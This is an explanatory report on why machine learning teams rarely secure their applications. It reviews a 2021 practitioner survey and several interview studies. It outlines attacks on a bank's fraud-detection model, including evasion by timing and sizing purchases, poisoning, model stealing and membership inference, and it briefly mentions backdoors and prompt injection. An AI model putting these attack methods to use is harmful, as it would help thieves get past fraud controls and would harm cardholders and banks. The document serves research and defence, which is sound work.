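# Security of machine learning applications and the gap between robustness research and practice

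## What it takes to secure a machine learning application

Machine learning is a way of building software in which an algorithm derives part of the program's behaviour from examples, rather than having programmers write every rule. Banks use it to detect stolen cards, and email providers use it to filter spam. These programs have opponents who profit from their mistakes. Application security is the work of finding, fixing and limiting the weaknesses that an attacker could use in software. For most kinds of software, it is an established trade with its own tools and job titles.

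Machine learning also has its own security research field, called adversarial machine learning or robustness research, which studies attacks on the learned part of a program and defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024. Yet in a 2021 survey of machine learning teams, securing the application ranked last for adoption among 14 recommended practices. Why do teams so rarely secure their applications, and would the research tell them how if they turned to it?

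### The model and the system around it

Running a learning algorithm over training data produces a model, which takes an input and returns an output such as a category or a probability. A model is of little use unless something collects and prepares its input and something or someone acts on its output. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as one component of a machine learning system. In the widest sense, that system is the whole product: input handling, hand-written rules, other software, and the people who act on the output.

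A bank's card fraud filter includes much besides the model. The chapter *Credit card fraud detection system* in the online textbook *Reproducible Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Le Borgne, Siblini and Lebichot, 2022) describes five layers of control. Suppose a thief tries to buy a phone from a web shop using stolen card details.

The payment terminal first runs conventional checks on whether the card is active, whether the balance and spending limit cover the price, and whether someone has made too many attempts. The request must then pass blocking rules, which are if-then statements that the bank's investigators write by hand. For example, a rule might deny any internet purchase from an unsecured website. These two layers must finish within milliseconds, and a purchase that passes both goes through.

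The model runs only after a purchase has been made. Software first adds aggregated features, the textbook's term for figures that summarise the card's past, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the place of the last one. A second set of hand-written rules turns these figures into scores. For example, a purchase less than an hour after one on another continent might score 0.95 for fraud. The model takes the same figures and estimates the probability of fraud from patterns in past transactions, including patterns that no investigator has thought of. A high score can get the card blocked, but it can't recover goods already bought. Investigators, who have time for only a few alerts a day, then telephone cardholders, mark each suspicious purchase as genuine or fraudulent, and return those labels to the system as training material.

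*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) uses about 180 million transactions from one payment network, too many to check by hand. Each transaction has about 250 features that experts designed for a production system. Fraud made up 0.29 percent of the transactions in the dataset, but the real share was lower because the researchers kept every card with a fraud on it and only one in twenty of the other cards.

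A purchase blocked by a rule never reaches the fraud detection model, and a thief who fools the model must still get past spending limits and investigators. A thief can also bribe an investigator instead of attacking the model.

### The ordinary work

Much of what protects the filter would protect any other software. Security teams have a familiar repertoire, which runs roughly in this order:

| Stage | Activity | On the fraud filter |
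|---|---|---|
| Design | Threat modelling: the team works out who might attack, and how | The team lists which fields of a payment request a thief controls |
| Writing code | Code review: a person reads the code | A colleague notices that the program trusts a country code supplied by the shop |
| Writing code | Static analysis: a tool searches the code for flaws without running it | The tool flags a database query that includes unchecked text |
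| Before release | Penetration testing: authorised testers look for ways to break in | Testers try to reach the screen where investigators label transactions |
| In use | Red teaming: an authorised group pursues a real attacker's goal by whatever route works | The group tries to get a fraud past all five layers, perhaps by posing as the cardholder on the telephone |
| In use | Logging: the software keeps a record of what happened | The bank can look up every score, every rule that fired and every changed label |
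| After an attack | Incident response: staff contain the damage and fix the cause | Staff block cards, remove false labels and go back to an earlier model |

A secure development lifecycle builds these activities into normal software development. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) observe in a NIST draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, that few standard methods of organising development cover security in detail, so organisations usually have to add it themselves. Their framework has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation's people and tools; protecting its code from tampering; producing software with few weaknesses, which includes threat modelling, review and testing; and responding to the weaknesses that remain after release. Version 1.1, which NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed as final in April 2026, has the same four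 groups.

Booth and colleagues recommend "shifting left", which means addressing security earlier in development, mainly because a flaw takes less effort to remove from a design than from a running product. They count bad configuration, misplaced trust and out-of-date risk analysis as vulnerabilities, along with coding errors. Their framework sets out outcomes and is explicitly not a checklist, so each organisation has to choose its own methods by weighing risk, cost and feasibility. NIST has also published a supplement for AI, but it addresses generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", so it does not cover a bank's fraud model.

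The practice in the 2021 survey involves much the same work. Its published description, SE-ML's *Assure Application Security*, lists code reviews, analysis tools, penetration testing and red teaming, and treats security as a continuous task because attackers keep improving. It adds that machine learning brings its own risks, both in training and in use.

### What machine learning adds

A programmer can fix a flawed blocking rule by rewriting the code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, and the bank's investigators can neither read it off nor correct it by hand. Anyone who can influence that data, or probe the model for weak spots, can attack it in ways that code review will not find. Vassilev and colleagues use the term adversarial machine learning only for attacks of this kind, which exploit the statistical nature of the technology, and leave attacks on the surrounding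 platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Four classes of attack come up repeatedly.

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, it is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice, and finding those changes is a mathematical problem in its own right. The thief with the stolen card has an easier task in one respect. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out that people look at only a few suspicious transactions, so a fraudulent one only has to get a low score from the model, even if it would look suspicious to a person. To keep the score low, the thief might shop at noon instead of three in the morning and keep each purchase under €80.

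A poisoning attack tampers with training data to change what a model learns. A gang could run hundreds of honest-looking purchases through one web shop so that the next version of the model treats the shop as safe, then use the shop for fraud. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), including an employee of the payments company Worldline, doubt that this is practical. They argue that a live system handles so many transactions every day that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough to matter. They acknowledge that retraining can give the most recent data outsized weight, which would make the attack easier. Attackers have tried poisoning outside fraud detection. Around 2016, according to Vassilev and colleagues, they sent Gmail millions of emails to try to mislead its spam classifier.

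Model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, means copying a model's behaviour by querying it. A gang with stolen cards could make many kinds of purchases, record which ones the bank stops, and train a substitute model on the results. The gang could then test frauds on the substitute without risk and commit the ones that pass. The substitute need not share the original's internal workings, because an input that fools one model often fools another model for the same task.

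Attackers use membership inference to find out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones, so an unusually small error on a record is a sign that the model was trained on it. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had fallen for a particular scam, an outsider with access to the model's scores and a copy of one customer's record could test whether that customer was a victim.

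Applications built on language models face a further attack, prompt injection, in which text that the model reads as data acts as an instruction.

Researchers have studied security threats to the model more than threats to the data or the rest of the machine learning system. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022), a literature survey, collected 52 papers on security threats, of which 30 concerned the model, 15 the data and 7 the system. The bank would therefore find many papers on the fourth layer of its filter and rather few on the other four.

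### Who attacks, and with what knowledge

How much any of these attacks should worry a bank depends on who might mount it. A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, the four elements that Apruzzese and colleagues list. *FRAUD-RLA* supplies most of the entries for the thief:

- The goal is to get as many frauds as possible accepted before the bank blocks the cards. (A saboteur might have another goal, such as setting off so many false alarms that the investigators stop paying attention.)
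- As for knowledge, the thief may understand in general how the bank computes its features. The thief does not have the model's internal numbers, which change over time, or the purchase history of the card.
- The thief's capabilities include choosing the amount of a purchase. Changing the fixed properties of the card is out of reach, and the supply of cards is limited.
- The strategy is to vary the purchases and watch which succeed, balancing the search for new patterns against repeating one that works.

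Changing one entry can change others. Some earlier papers assume the thief has malware on the victim's device, so the purchase history is no longer secret. But planting malware is much harder than cloning a card, as Lunghi and colleagues note in *FRAUD-RLA*, and needing it limits how many customers the thief can attack.

Researchers use three terms to describe how much an attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Anything in between is grey-box. A dishonest employee with a copy of the bank's model and its data has white-box access, while the thief's access is much closer to black-box.

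The argument for assuming white-box access rests on the old computer security rule that a defence should not depend on secrecy, because secrets leak. Vassilev and colleagues add that white-box tests measure a system against the worst possible adversary. *FRAUD-RLA* accepts the rule in general but makes an exception for card fraud, because a skilled attacker might talk an employee into revealing the bank's secrets but is unlikely to do so often enough to threaten the fraud filter at scale. The exception seems reasonable when the attacker is an outside thief but not when the attacker is an employee who already knows the secrets, which is a reason to list both as possible attackers.

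Black-box attacks also assume that queries are easy to make. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, a trivial number against a model behind an open web interface. But a thief trying to get past a fraud detector must make a purchase on a stolen card for each query, and may not learn the result right away. Lunghi and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that an accepted purchase can still lead to a blocked card after investigators review it.

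No defence can stop an attacker with unlimited money and time. Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) therefore describe the purpose of security as raising the attacker's costs, and they also count the defender's costs, which can be high in fraud detection. They warn that a bank is vulnerable to the next clever attack if it underestimates the threat, but that overestimating it may lead the bank to harden its model in a way that reduces accuracy, causing false alarms or missed ordinary frauds.

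### Three meanings of "robust"

In discussions of machine learning security, "robust" sometimes means resistant to random noise. For example, a payment terminal with a wrong clock or a missing merchant code should not turn an honest purchase into an alert. In robustness research, the word usually means resistant to inputs that an attacker has chosen. A model can easily have one kind of robustness without the other, because few random errors land where the model is weakest, whereas an attacker searches for those weaknesses. A fraud filter that copes with a million garbled records might still pass a fraudulent purchase whose amount and time the attacker chose, such as €79.99 at noon.

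Engineers also call a whole system robust when it limits the damage after any part of it fails, including the model. A daily spending limit gives the bank some of that robustness without any change to the model. Adversarial training, the best-known defence from the research literature, works only on the model. Engineers train the model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. According to the 2023 paper, this helps considerably against the attacks used in training but typically guarantees little against other kinds. It also does not stop an attacker who has stolen a password to the investigators' screen.

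## The 2021 survey that found application security least adopted

In 2019 an expert group at the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy machine learning, meaning machine learning that is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines list seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety", but do not explain how engineers can meet them. *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2021) aims to turn requirements like these into concrete practices, and reports a survey of how far teams followed each one. Practice T6, "Assure application security", was the least adopted of the 14.

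That result rests on 42 responses to one broad question. The survey could not test the accompanying explanation that research on machine learning security is hard to apply.

### From 13 articles to 42 responses

The researchers searched Google and Google Scholar for practices. Each query paired machine learning, deep learning or AI with one of eight themes: robustness, privacy, fairness, bias, interpretable, transparent, ethical and auditable. Security was not one of the themes. After discarding anything from before 2016, they had 13 relevant articles, and they merged the recurring problems and solutions into 14 practices.

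Most of the 14 practices concern fairness, explanation or governance. T6 is the only one in the coding category, and its two references are a US government plan for AI research and a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues on how AI developers can back up their claims. Neither is a study of attacks on models, so robustness research contributed little directly to defining T6.

*Designing Robust Autonomous Systems*, Serban's 2022 doctoral thesis, describes the first version of the researchers' questionnaire, which covered 29 general engineering practices and drew 313 usable responses in 2020. The slides for Serban's talk *Engineering best practices for machine learning* list all 29 practices, and none is about security.

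For the 2021 survey, the researchers added a question for each new practice. Respondents could answer "not at all", "partially", "mostly" or "completely". In three months, 103 people responded. The researchers dropped anyone who was not on a team using machine learning or who had skipped more than half of either the background questions or the practice questions. That left 42 responses. Serban and colleagues call these complete, but respondents needed to answer only half of the practice questions, so fewer than 42 may have answered the one on security.

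Application security (T6) had the lowest adoption, though the paper's text gives no percentage for it. Risk assessments (T10) and third-party audits (T14) were also uncommon. T6 and T10 are the only practices that the researchers matched to the requirement of technical robustness and safety, and both had low adoption. Adoption was slightly higher for explaining results to users (T12), providing safe channels for raising concerns (T13) and using interpretable models (T4). Deciding trade-offs through an established team process (T8) and establishing values for responsible AI (T9) were among the most adopted practices.

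### How firm is last place?

Serban and colleagues combined two kinds of work in T6, ordinary software security and model robustness, which a team can do separately. A bank's team that reviews all the code of its fraud filter and hires penetration testers every year, but has never tried an evasion attack on the model, could fairly answer "partially". So could a team that has used adversarial training but has never looked for holes in its login page. Readers therefore cannot tell from a low T6 score which kind of work teams neglect, and this matters because the researchers' explanation applies mainly to the model.

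Some teams may have had no suitable answer to the security question, which offered only the four standard answers. For the first five practices, the researchers added options such as "we do not process data related to people", and more than a fifth of respondents chose such an option on the questions about social bias and discriminatory data. In the catalogue of SE-ML, their project, the researchers recommend the security practice for applications that have an external interface or use personal or sensitive data. A university group that trains models on public images and never releases them has no such application, so it would have to answer "not at all". The paper does not break the 42 down by type of organisation. In the 2020 survey, research organisations adopted fewer practices than technology companies, but about as many when Serban excluded the deployment practices.

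Respondents also graded their own teams. Their answers could be too low if people who work on models didn't know that a separate security department tests the finished product, or too high if they were generous to their team. Serban and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave more objective measurement to future work.

Even if every answer were accurate, the sample of 42 would be small. The table below gives hypothetical counts of teams that had adopted a practice. The 95 percent interval is roughly the range of true adoption rates compatible with each count if the sample were random.

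| Imaginary result | Share of teams | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Application security: 8 of 42 | 19% | 10% to 33% |
| Third-party audit: 12 of 42 | 29% | 17% to 44% |
| Responsible AI values: 24 of 42 | 57% | 42% to 71% |

The first two intervals overlap for most of their length, but this is not conclusive because the same teams answered both questions. A better test uses only the teams that adopted one practice without the other. If 5 teams did both, then 3 had only secured the application and 7 had only had an audit. If the two practices were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would still turn up about one time in three. A survey would need around 200 teams to have a good chance of detecting a gap of this size.

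The third interval is well separated from the first. These numbers are enough to distinguish the top of the ranking from the bottom, but not to show that T6 belonged below audits.

One of the 14 practices also had to come last. If all of them had a true adoption rate of 30 percent, and answers to different questions were unrelated, chance alone would typically put the lowest at about 8 of the 42 teams.

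The ranking rule can matter too. In the 2020 survey, the researchers ranked each practice by the share of teams that answered "completely", at least "mostly", and at least "partially", then averaged the three ranks. One practice had shares of 9.6, 34.0 and 65.9 percent, which put it 22nd, 23rd and 19th. Serban and colleagues give no rule for the 2021 ranking, and a different rule might have changed which practice came last if the lowest few were close.

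None of these calculations corrects for how respondents were recruited. For the 2020 survey, the researchers asked their contacts to pass the questionnaire on and advertised it on Twitter, Medium and through meetup groups. People who volunteer for a survey about good engineering probably care about it more than most. If so, real adoption in 2021 was lower than the survey results.

At most, the survey shows that few of the teams that responded had done much about security, and that T6 was near the bottom of the list.

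### What the researchers measured next

Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2022) added interviews to the survey in *The State of Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* and concluded that teams tend to neglect the trustworthiness practices as a group. Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2024) then included the work in a journal article, *Software engineering practices for machine learning*, on adoption, its effects and the assessment of teams.

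Deve's master's thesis at Leiden University, *The data-driven development of a maturity model for machine learning teams* (2024), used the project's data to build a ladder of levels on which teams can place themselves. The data contained 504 responses, but only 126 came from the questionnaire that included T6, 23 more than in the 2021 paper. Deve removed every question that appeared in only one version so that all teams would have answered the same questions. That left 139 teams and scores for 28 practices. T6 was among the 17 practices without a score.

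The practices that scored closest to application security were ordinary software engineering ones. Sixty of the 139 teams had mostly or completely adopted static analysis to check code quality, and 42 had done so for automated regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. By comparison, 102 teams had a training objective that was easy to measure. Many machine learning teams were evidently skipping checks that require no new research.

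Deve still had to assign T6 to one of the model's three levels. Common practices count as easy ones in the model, and the least common third initially goes to the highest level. Deve first placed T6 there because it resembles regression testing, which also looks for bugs. Deve then moved both to the middle level, since both can be part of the automatic checks that run whenever someone changes the code. Risk assessments and audits went to the highest level because Deve judged that they take more effort. The least adopted practice in the survey therefore counts as intermediate in the model, based on a judgement about similar practices and not a new measurement.

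In 2025 the project, under the name SE4ML, reviewed 108 articles on engineering practices from 2022 to 2025 rather than surveying teams again. Security falls under responsible machine learning, the topic with the most substantial body of work, and is not among the three areas the review lists as underrepresented. But only three of the 108 titles mention security or vulnerabilities, and none mentions adversarial attacks. Most of the papers on adversarial machine learning that NIST counted for roughly the same period must have appeared outside the literature the review searched, so an engineer who keeps up with the software engineering literature could easily miss them.

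More recent surveys have larger samples but different questions. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, polled 536 security and IT practitioners and asked 57 senior security leaders further questions. It found that 76 percent had a role in governing their organisation's AI, while more than half said that no formal audit frameworks existed to support such work. This is consistent with the low adoption of audits in 2021. However, SANS asked security staff about AI across a whole organisation, whereas machine learning teams in the 2021 survey reported on their own practices. A security officer can help govern a chatbot that the company bought from a supplier even if nobody has tested it for weaknesses.

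Some of the SANS figures are easy to misread as evidence about T6. The share of practitioners using AI as a tool in red team work rose from 33 percent in 2025 to 61 percent in 2026, but this figure does not show how many had red-teamed an AI system. 78 percent of organisations reported confirmed or suspected "AI-enabled" attacks, which use AI but do not necessarily target it. The survey's 14 sponsors include several companies that sell security products.

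### The two hypotheses

Serban and colleagues suggested that few teams had adopted the security practice, T6, because the academic literature is large but "still limited in its applicability". As an example, they said that all defences against adversarial examples had been breached. They also suggested that mature legislation, such as the right to an explanation, had encouraged teams to adopt the more popular practices of explaining results, using interpretable models and providing channels for concerns. They tested neither hypothesis. The survey questions covered what teams did and what effects they perceived, but not why they had left a practice out, and the paper does not compare teams working under different laws.

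The applicability hypothesis explains only part of the pattern. A team has good reason not to install a broken defence against adversarial examples, but that is no reason to skip code review or penetration testing. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why few teams assessed their risks or had an audit, since neither requires a working defence. Serban notes in the slides that completely robust algorithms are out of reach, but that a robust system can make up for some of an algorithm's weaknesses, as the bank's daily spending limit does. Still, a team that looks up how to protect its model and finds one broken defence after another might well give up on the subject.

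The researchers did not always explain the result in the same way. In a blog post, *Why do ML engineers struggle to build trustworthy ML applications?*, Serban and Visser wrote that most defences, rather than all, had been breached, and that the largest factor was probably the lack of an "off the shelf" solution. A defence can work well in a laboratory without anyone having turned it into a product. If that is the main obstacle, a software company could close much of the gap with existing research, whereas weak defences would require better research.

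A third possibility is that security was a low priority. In *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, Serban and Visser (2021) asked software architects, who decide how the parts of a system fit together, what had driven their decisions in a recent project. In the 48 responses they kept out of 53, scalability and hardware were among the leading considerations, while privacy and security ranked very low. The study also lists 20 challenges in designing systems with machine learning, compiled from 42 articles and ten interviews, and none of these challenges concerns an attacker.

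An architect can care about security without counting it among the main influences on a design, so the low ranking does not prove indifference. But if architects put scaling a product first, better defences might change little. Serban and Visser explained the ranking with the same conjecture about limited applicability. Repeating it adds no evidence, since this survey did not ask for reasons either. Low demand could even be a cause of limited applicability, because researchers have less reason to make defences usable if teams rarely ask for them.

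In the architecture study, none of the ten practitioners interviewed reported regulatory restrictions on their projects, which Serban and Visser attributed to machine learning rules that were still in draft or not yet enforceable. This is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that mature legislation was already changing what teams did, although ten people are too few to rule it out, and they may not have thought of general data protection law as a restriction on machine learning. The hypothesis can still be tested, because if it is right, a binding duty to secure machine learning systems should raise the adoption of T6. The EU has since included such a duty for high-risk systems in its AI Act.

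## Interviews and questionnaires on why teams do not defend their models

Serban and colleagues could only guess why teams had left security out. Since 2020, other researchers have asked practitioners directly. Their samples are small and mostly volunteers, but the practitioners describe in their own words what they had heard of, what worried them and whose job they thought security was. In the most detailed of these studies, only one of 21 practitioners had ever put a defence in place. Across the studies, few had given up on a defence because it failed.

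### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews that Microsoft staff held at 28 organisations. At each, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, and most of the others in healthcare, government, consulting or banking. Eighteen of the 28 had more than 1,000 employees.

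All 28 said that the security of AI systems mattered to their business. Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", and thought that attacks on models looked futuristic by comparison. (Spearphishing is a fraudulent message written for one particular victim.)

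Kumar and colleagues give two versions of the best-known result. In their findings, they write that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, leaving out three government bodies that had given no satisfactory answer. In their introduction, the figure is 25 of 28. The two agree if the introduction counts the three missing answers as a lack of tools, so 22 of 25 is safer to cite. The accompanying table lists 22 noes and three yeses to a differently worded question, whether the organisation secures its machine learning systems today. An organisation without special tools could still protect its systems, for example by limiting who can query a model.

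The interviewers then showed each organisation a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would hurt it most. Poisoning came first with 10 choices, followed by model stealing with 6. Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) got 4, as did backdoors, which make a model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in the input. Membership inference got 3 and adversarial examples only 2, although researchers had studied adversarial examples more than any other attack. These numbers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.

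No organisation chose the supply chain, the outside code and model files that a system depends on, although it can be an easy way in for attackers. But each organisation could name only one attack, so some may well have worried about the supply chain without putting it first. Kumar and colleagues also cite the same paper as their example of a backdoor and of a supply chain attack, so some of the four organisations that chose backdoors may have had a tampered model from a supplier in mind.

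Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay contributed to the fear of poisoning. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse within a day of its launch because it learned from what Twitter users sent it. A financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining why it chose poisoning. The incident is a reason to look into poisoning, but it is weak evidence of how likely the attack is against a product that learns in some other way.

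Many security analysts wrongly assumed that popular machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were hardened against attacks on models, because Google and Facebook had released them. Ten of the organisations rented machine learning from a cloud provider, and a respondent at one of them, who also worked in security, wrongly expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

The sample included no startups and leaned towards organisations that have to take security seriously, mostly in the United States and Europe. That makes the low level of knowledge more surprising, since one would expect a cybersecurity company to know more about attacks than a retailer.

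### How practitioners picture an attack

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, tried to measure what practitioners know. They advertised an online questionnaire on social media, including LinkedIn and Reddit, from July to October 2020. Of its 1,471 visitors, 94 finished it. Excluding students left 83 practitioners, most of whom worked in Europe.

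The questionnaire described four attacks: poisoning, evasion, model inversion and impersonation (passing off the attacker's input as someone else's). Twenty-four percent of respondents had never heard of any of them, even with a short explanation next to each name. Yet 65 percent called securing their models important or very important. Respondents' ratings of security's importance had almost no relation to how much they knew about it (a correlation of 0.07). Boenisch and colleagues add that their introduction told respondents the study was about security awareness, which may have encouraged them to call security important.

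They also combined answers about attacks and defences into an awareness score from 0 to 1. The median was 0.39, and they describe awareness as relatively low. The score is weak evidence for that because it is scaled so that the best-informed respondent gets 1 and the worst-informed gets 0, and a group of experts could have the same median. The score is more useful for comparing respondents. Those who had worked with machine learning for longer scored higher, while a higher degree or a larger employer made no detectable difference. Only 30 percent of respondents had learned anything about machine learning security or privacy at university.

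The study's title quotes part of a respondent's remark, which continues "mainly because they are research oriented rather than production oriented systems". A model that never leaves the laboratory has few attackers, so the full remark is closer to a quick risk assessment than to an admission of ignorance.

Interviews are better than questionnaires at bringing out why teams do not defend their models. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022). Two multinationals had declined to take part after internal risk assessments. The participants drew their machine learning project on a digital whiteboard and considered where someone could attack it. The interviewers then described specific attacks and asked how each might work against that project.

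Many participants confused attacks on the model with ordinary break-ins. One, who worked in healthcare, said that an attacker attempting evasion would have to know "which keys we use". Another thought that membership inference required logging in to the company's computer. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious Python modules, which are a real but different danger. None of these attacks on the model requires a break-in. A thief who shops at noon to get past a bank's fraud filter needs a stolen card but no password. Someone who believes that every attack starts with a break-in will naturally conclude that access control protects the model too.

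About half of the participants (7 of 15) doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability, and four thought the problem was someone else's responsibility. Thirteen mentioned defences, and all thirteen included an ordinary one such as encryption or passwords. Eight also described a measure that makes the model harder to attack, though they had often introduced it for another reason. Three companies, for instance, had people check the model's data or results but did not think of this as security. A practitioner at such a company could therefore sincerely but wrongly report in a survey that the team had no defence against poisoning.

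The practitioners took a broader view than much of the research, since most academic attacks deal with a model on its own. Eleven of the 15 presented their project as a series of steps, and five drew the model as one part of a larger system. A participant in cybersecurity had seen plenty of criminals commit "semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI or the processes", and thought these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

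### The attacks they had met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. Twenty-four, or 17.3 percent, said yes. But six of them described data breaches, four described other ordinary attacks, such as hijacking the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

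That leaves five attacks on machine learning, or 3.6 percent of the sample. Three were evasion. In one, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The remaining two attacks were poisoning. One was described only in a vague remark about retraining. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. The clearest cases of deliberate attack, those by the job seekers and the labellers, required no mathematics.

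The true rate could be higher. A team that does not watch for attacks will miss subtle ones, and 35 of the respondents were academics without industry experience, who had fewer chances to see an attack on a product. The reported rate could also be too high, because the researchers recruited partly in online communities, including one for users of a toolbox for attacking and defending models. People there are likely to know more about the subject than most.

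Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents for the most pressing security challenge in their daily work. Worries about data, such as leaks or the difficulty of sharing it safely, came up 52 times, ordinary security 35 times, and attacks on machine learning 21 times. The researchers then described individual attacks and asked why each was relevant or irrelevant. The table shows the most common reasons and how many replies gave each.

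| Attack | Why it is irrelevant | Why it is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Outsiders cannot reach the training data (14); it does not fit the application (9); no credible attacker (8) | It matters in this application (10); it would harm performance (9) |
| Evasion | The attacker cannot reach the inputs (11); it does not fit the application (10); no credible attacker (7) | It would harm performance (11) |
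| Membership inference | It does not fit the application (10); the data is not sensitive (9) | It would be a data breach (21) |
| Model stealing | It does not fit the application (13); outsiders cannot query the model (7) | It would cost the company intellectual property (8) |

Many of the reasons respondents gave for not worrying about attacks were good. One respondent's company trained its models on clinical studies that it ran itself, so it had little to fear from strangers poisoning the data. Other reasons did not address the threat. Five respondents dismissed evasion with arguments about training data, which evasion does not change. Another relied on login controls, monitoring and encryption, which do little against a customer who has a valid account and chooses the inputs carefully. Grosse and colleagues did not inspect anyone's system, so they could not tell which judgements were sound.

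### Three barriers in a banking project

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, studied what keeps practitioners from defending their models. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. All had worked for at least a year on predictive models, or the data for them, in a company. The advertisement did not mention security, so the study was less likely than a security questionnaire to attract people who already cared about security. Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning.

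Mink and colleagues found barriers to learning about attacks, judging the risk, and acting on it. One participant, P08, faced all three. P08 was a data scientist and manager with seven years' experience who worked on predictions and product recommendations in banking. The models used sensitive financial data to predict property prices and credit scores, among other things. Clients could send inputs to the models and receive their outputs.

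P08 had heard about attacks on models only through podcasts, which covered the hacking in more detail than the modelling. Other participants had also come across the subject by chance. They learned what their projects, training courses or degrees required, which hardly ever included attacks on models. Company security courses dealt with passwords and phishing. P15, who worked for a data science contractor, had taken privacy and security certifications because big clients wanted them. This suggests that customers could create demand for better knowledge of attacks on models, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in the subject that a customer could ask for.

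Participants who looked for material had trouble using it. Three had encountered the subject at university, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. P02 had to read academic papers three or four times to understand them. P03 complained that papers rarely explained whether a technique was feasible in practice, and P07, who worked for a defence contractor, guessed that only one practitioner in ten could read them at all. These accounts are the most direct support in these studies for Serban and colleagues' suspicion that the literature is hard to apply. However, the complaints are about how researchers explain their methods, and nobody quoted here had tested a defence and seen an attack succeed against it.

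P08 was fairly relaxed about risk, saying, "In terms of security, I think we are covered". P08 saw the security team as the first line of defence and worried mostly about data breaches. A security team can keep intruders out of a database, but a dishonest client who is allowed to query a credit model might try membership inference without breaking in. Mink and colleagues therefore call P08's confidence misguided. They had no access to the models, so they could not say how much information the models' answers would reveal or whether any client had a reason to try.

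P15 made a clearer mistake. P15 had considered adversarial examples but dismissed them, believing that an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems. In fact, black-box access is enough, and the contractor's models could be queried through an API.

Better testing might have corrected such beliefs, but only one of the 21 participants had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. They did test in other ways. P05 offered colleagues a treat if they could break a model with any input. This is a sensible way to find ordinary errors, but an attacker who computes the input will find weaknesses that a few colleagues are unlikely to find by hand. P15's team regularly compared new data with data from a month earlier, which might reveal a clumsy poisoning attack, though that was not the purpose.

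P08 called the information security team "relatively isolated" and said, "We have never worked on a project together". This makes the earlier confidence look less justified, because P08 was relying on that team to protect models it had never worked on. Mink and colleagues interviewed only the machine learning side, so we do not know whether the security team thought the models were its job. The security analysts in the Microsoft interviews had often relied on whoever wrote the libraries, so each group can sincerely believe that another has dealt with the problem.

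Among the other participants, P17 assigned responsibility for security to the security programmer, P01 to the web developers, and P11 to security or IT staff, while P20 thought the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. P09 said nobody cared about it in the companies where they had worked. P17 also said that project deadlines left no time for defences, and P07 thought adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Participants also worried that defences could reduce accuracy. P11 said a bank would refuse to lose money that way, but P17 thought customers would accept the loss if the threat was serious enough.

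Many participants said they would first look for a ready-made solution in a software library or on their cloud platform, but none of them knew of one. These answers partly support Serban and Visser, who had given the lack of an off-the-shelf solution as the most likely reason for low adoption. However, Kumar and colleagues had already listed two free libraries, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, that let developers try attacks on their own models. P15 could have used one of them to check the belief about adversarial examples. Several participants suggested adding such tests to the libraries and platforms that practitioners use every day, which would not require a new defence.

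The participants were freelancers aged 23 to 37, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from them. The study aimed to identify barriers, not to measure how common each one is. Freelancers may also have less contact with a company's security department than permanent staff, which would make isolation look more widespread than it is. Interviews also cannot show that removing a barrier would lead anyone to install a defence. Mink and colleagues did not recommend a particular defence, partly because it was uncertain whether current defences would keep working. They recommended making someone in the machine learning team an advocate for security and preparing to respond to attacks.

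### Do people worry more when they know more?

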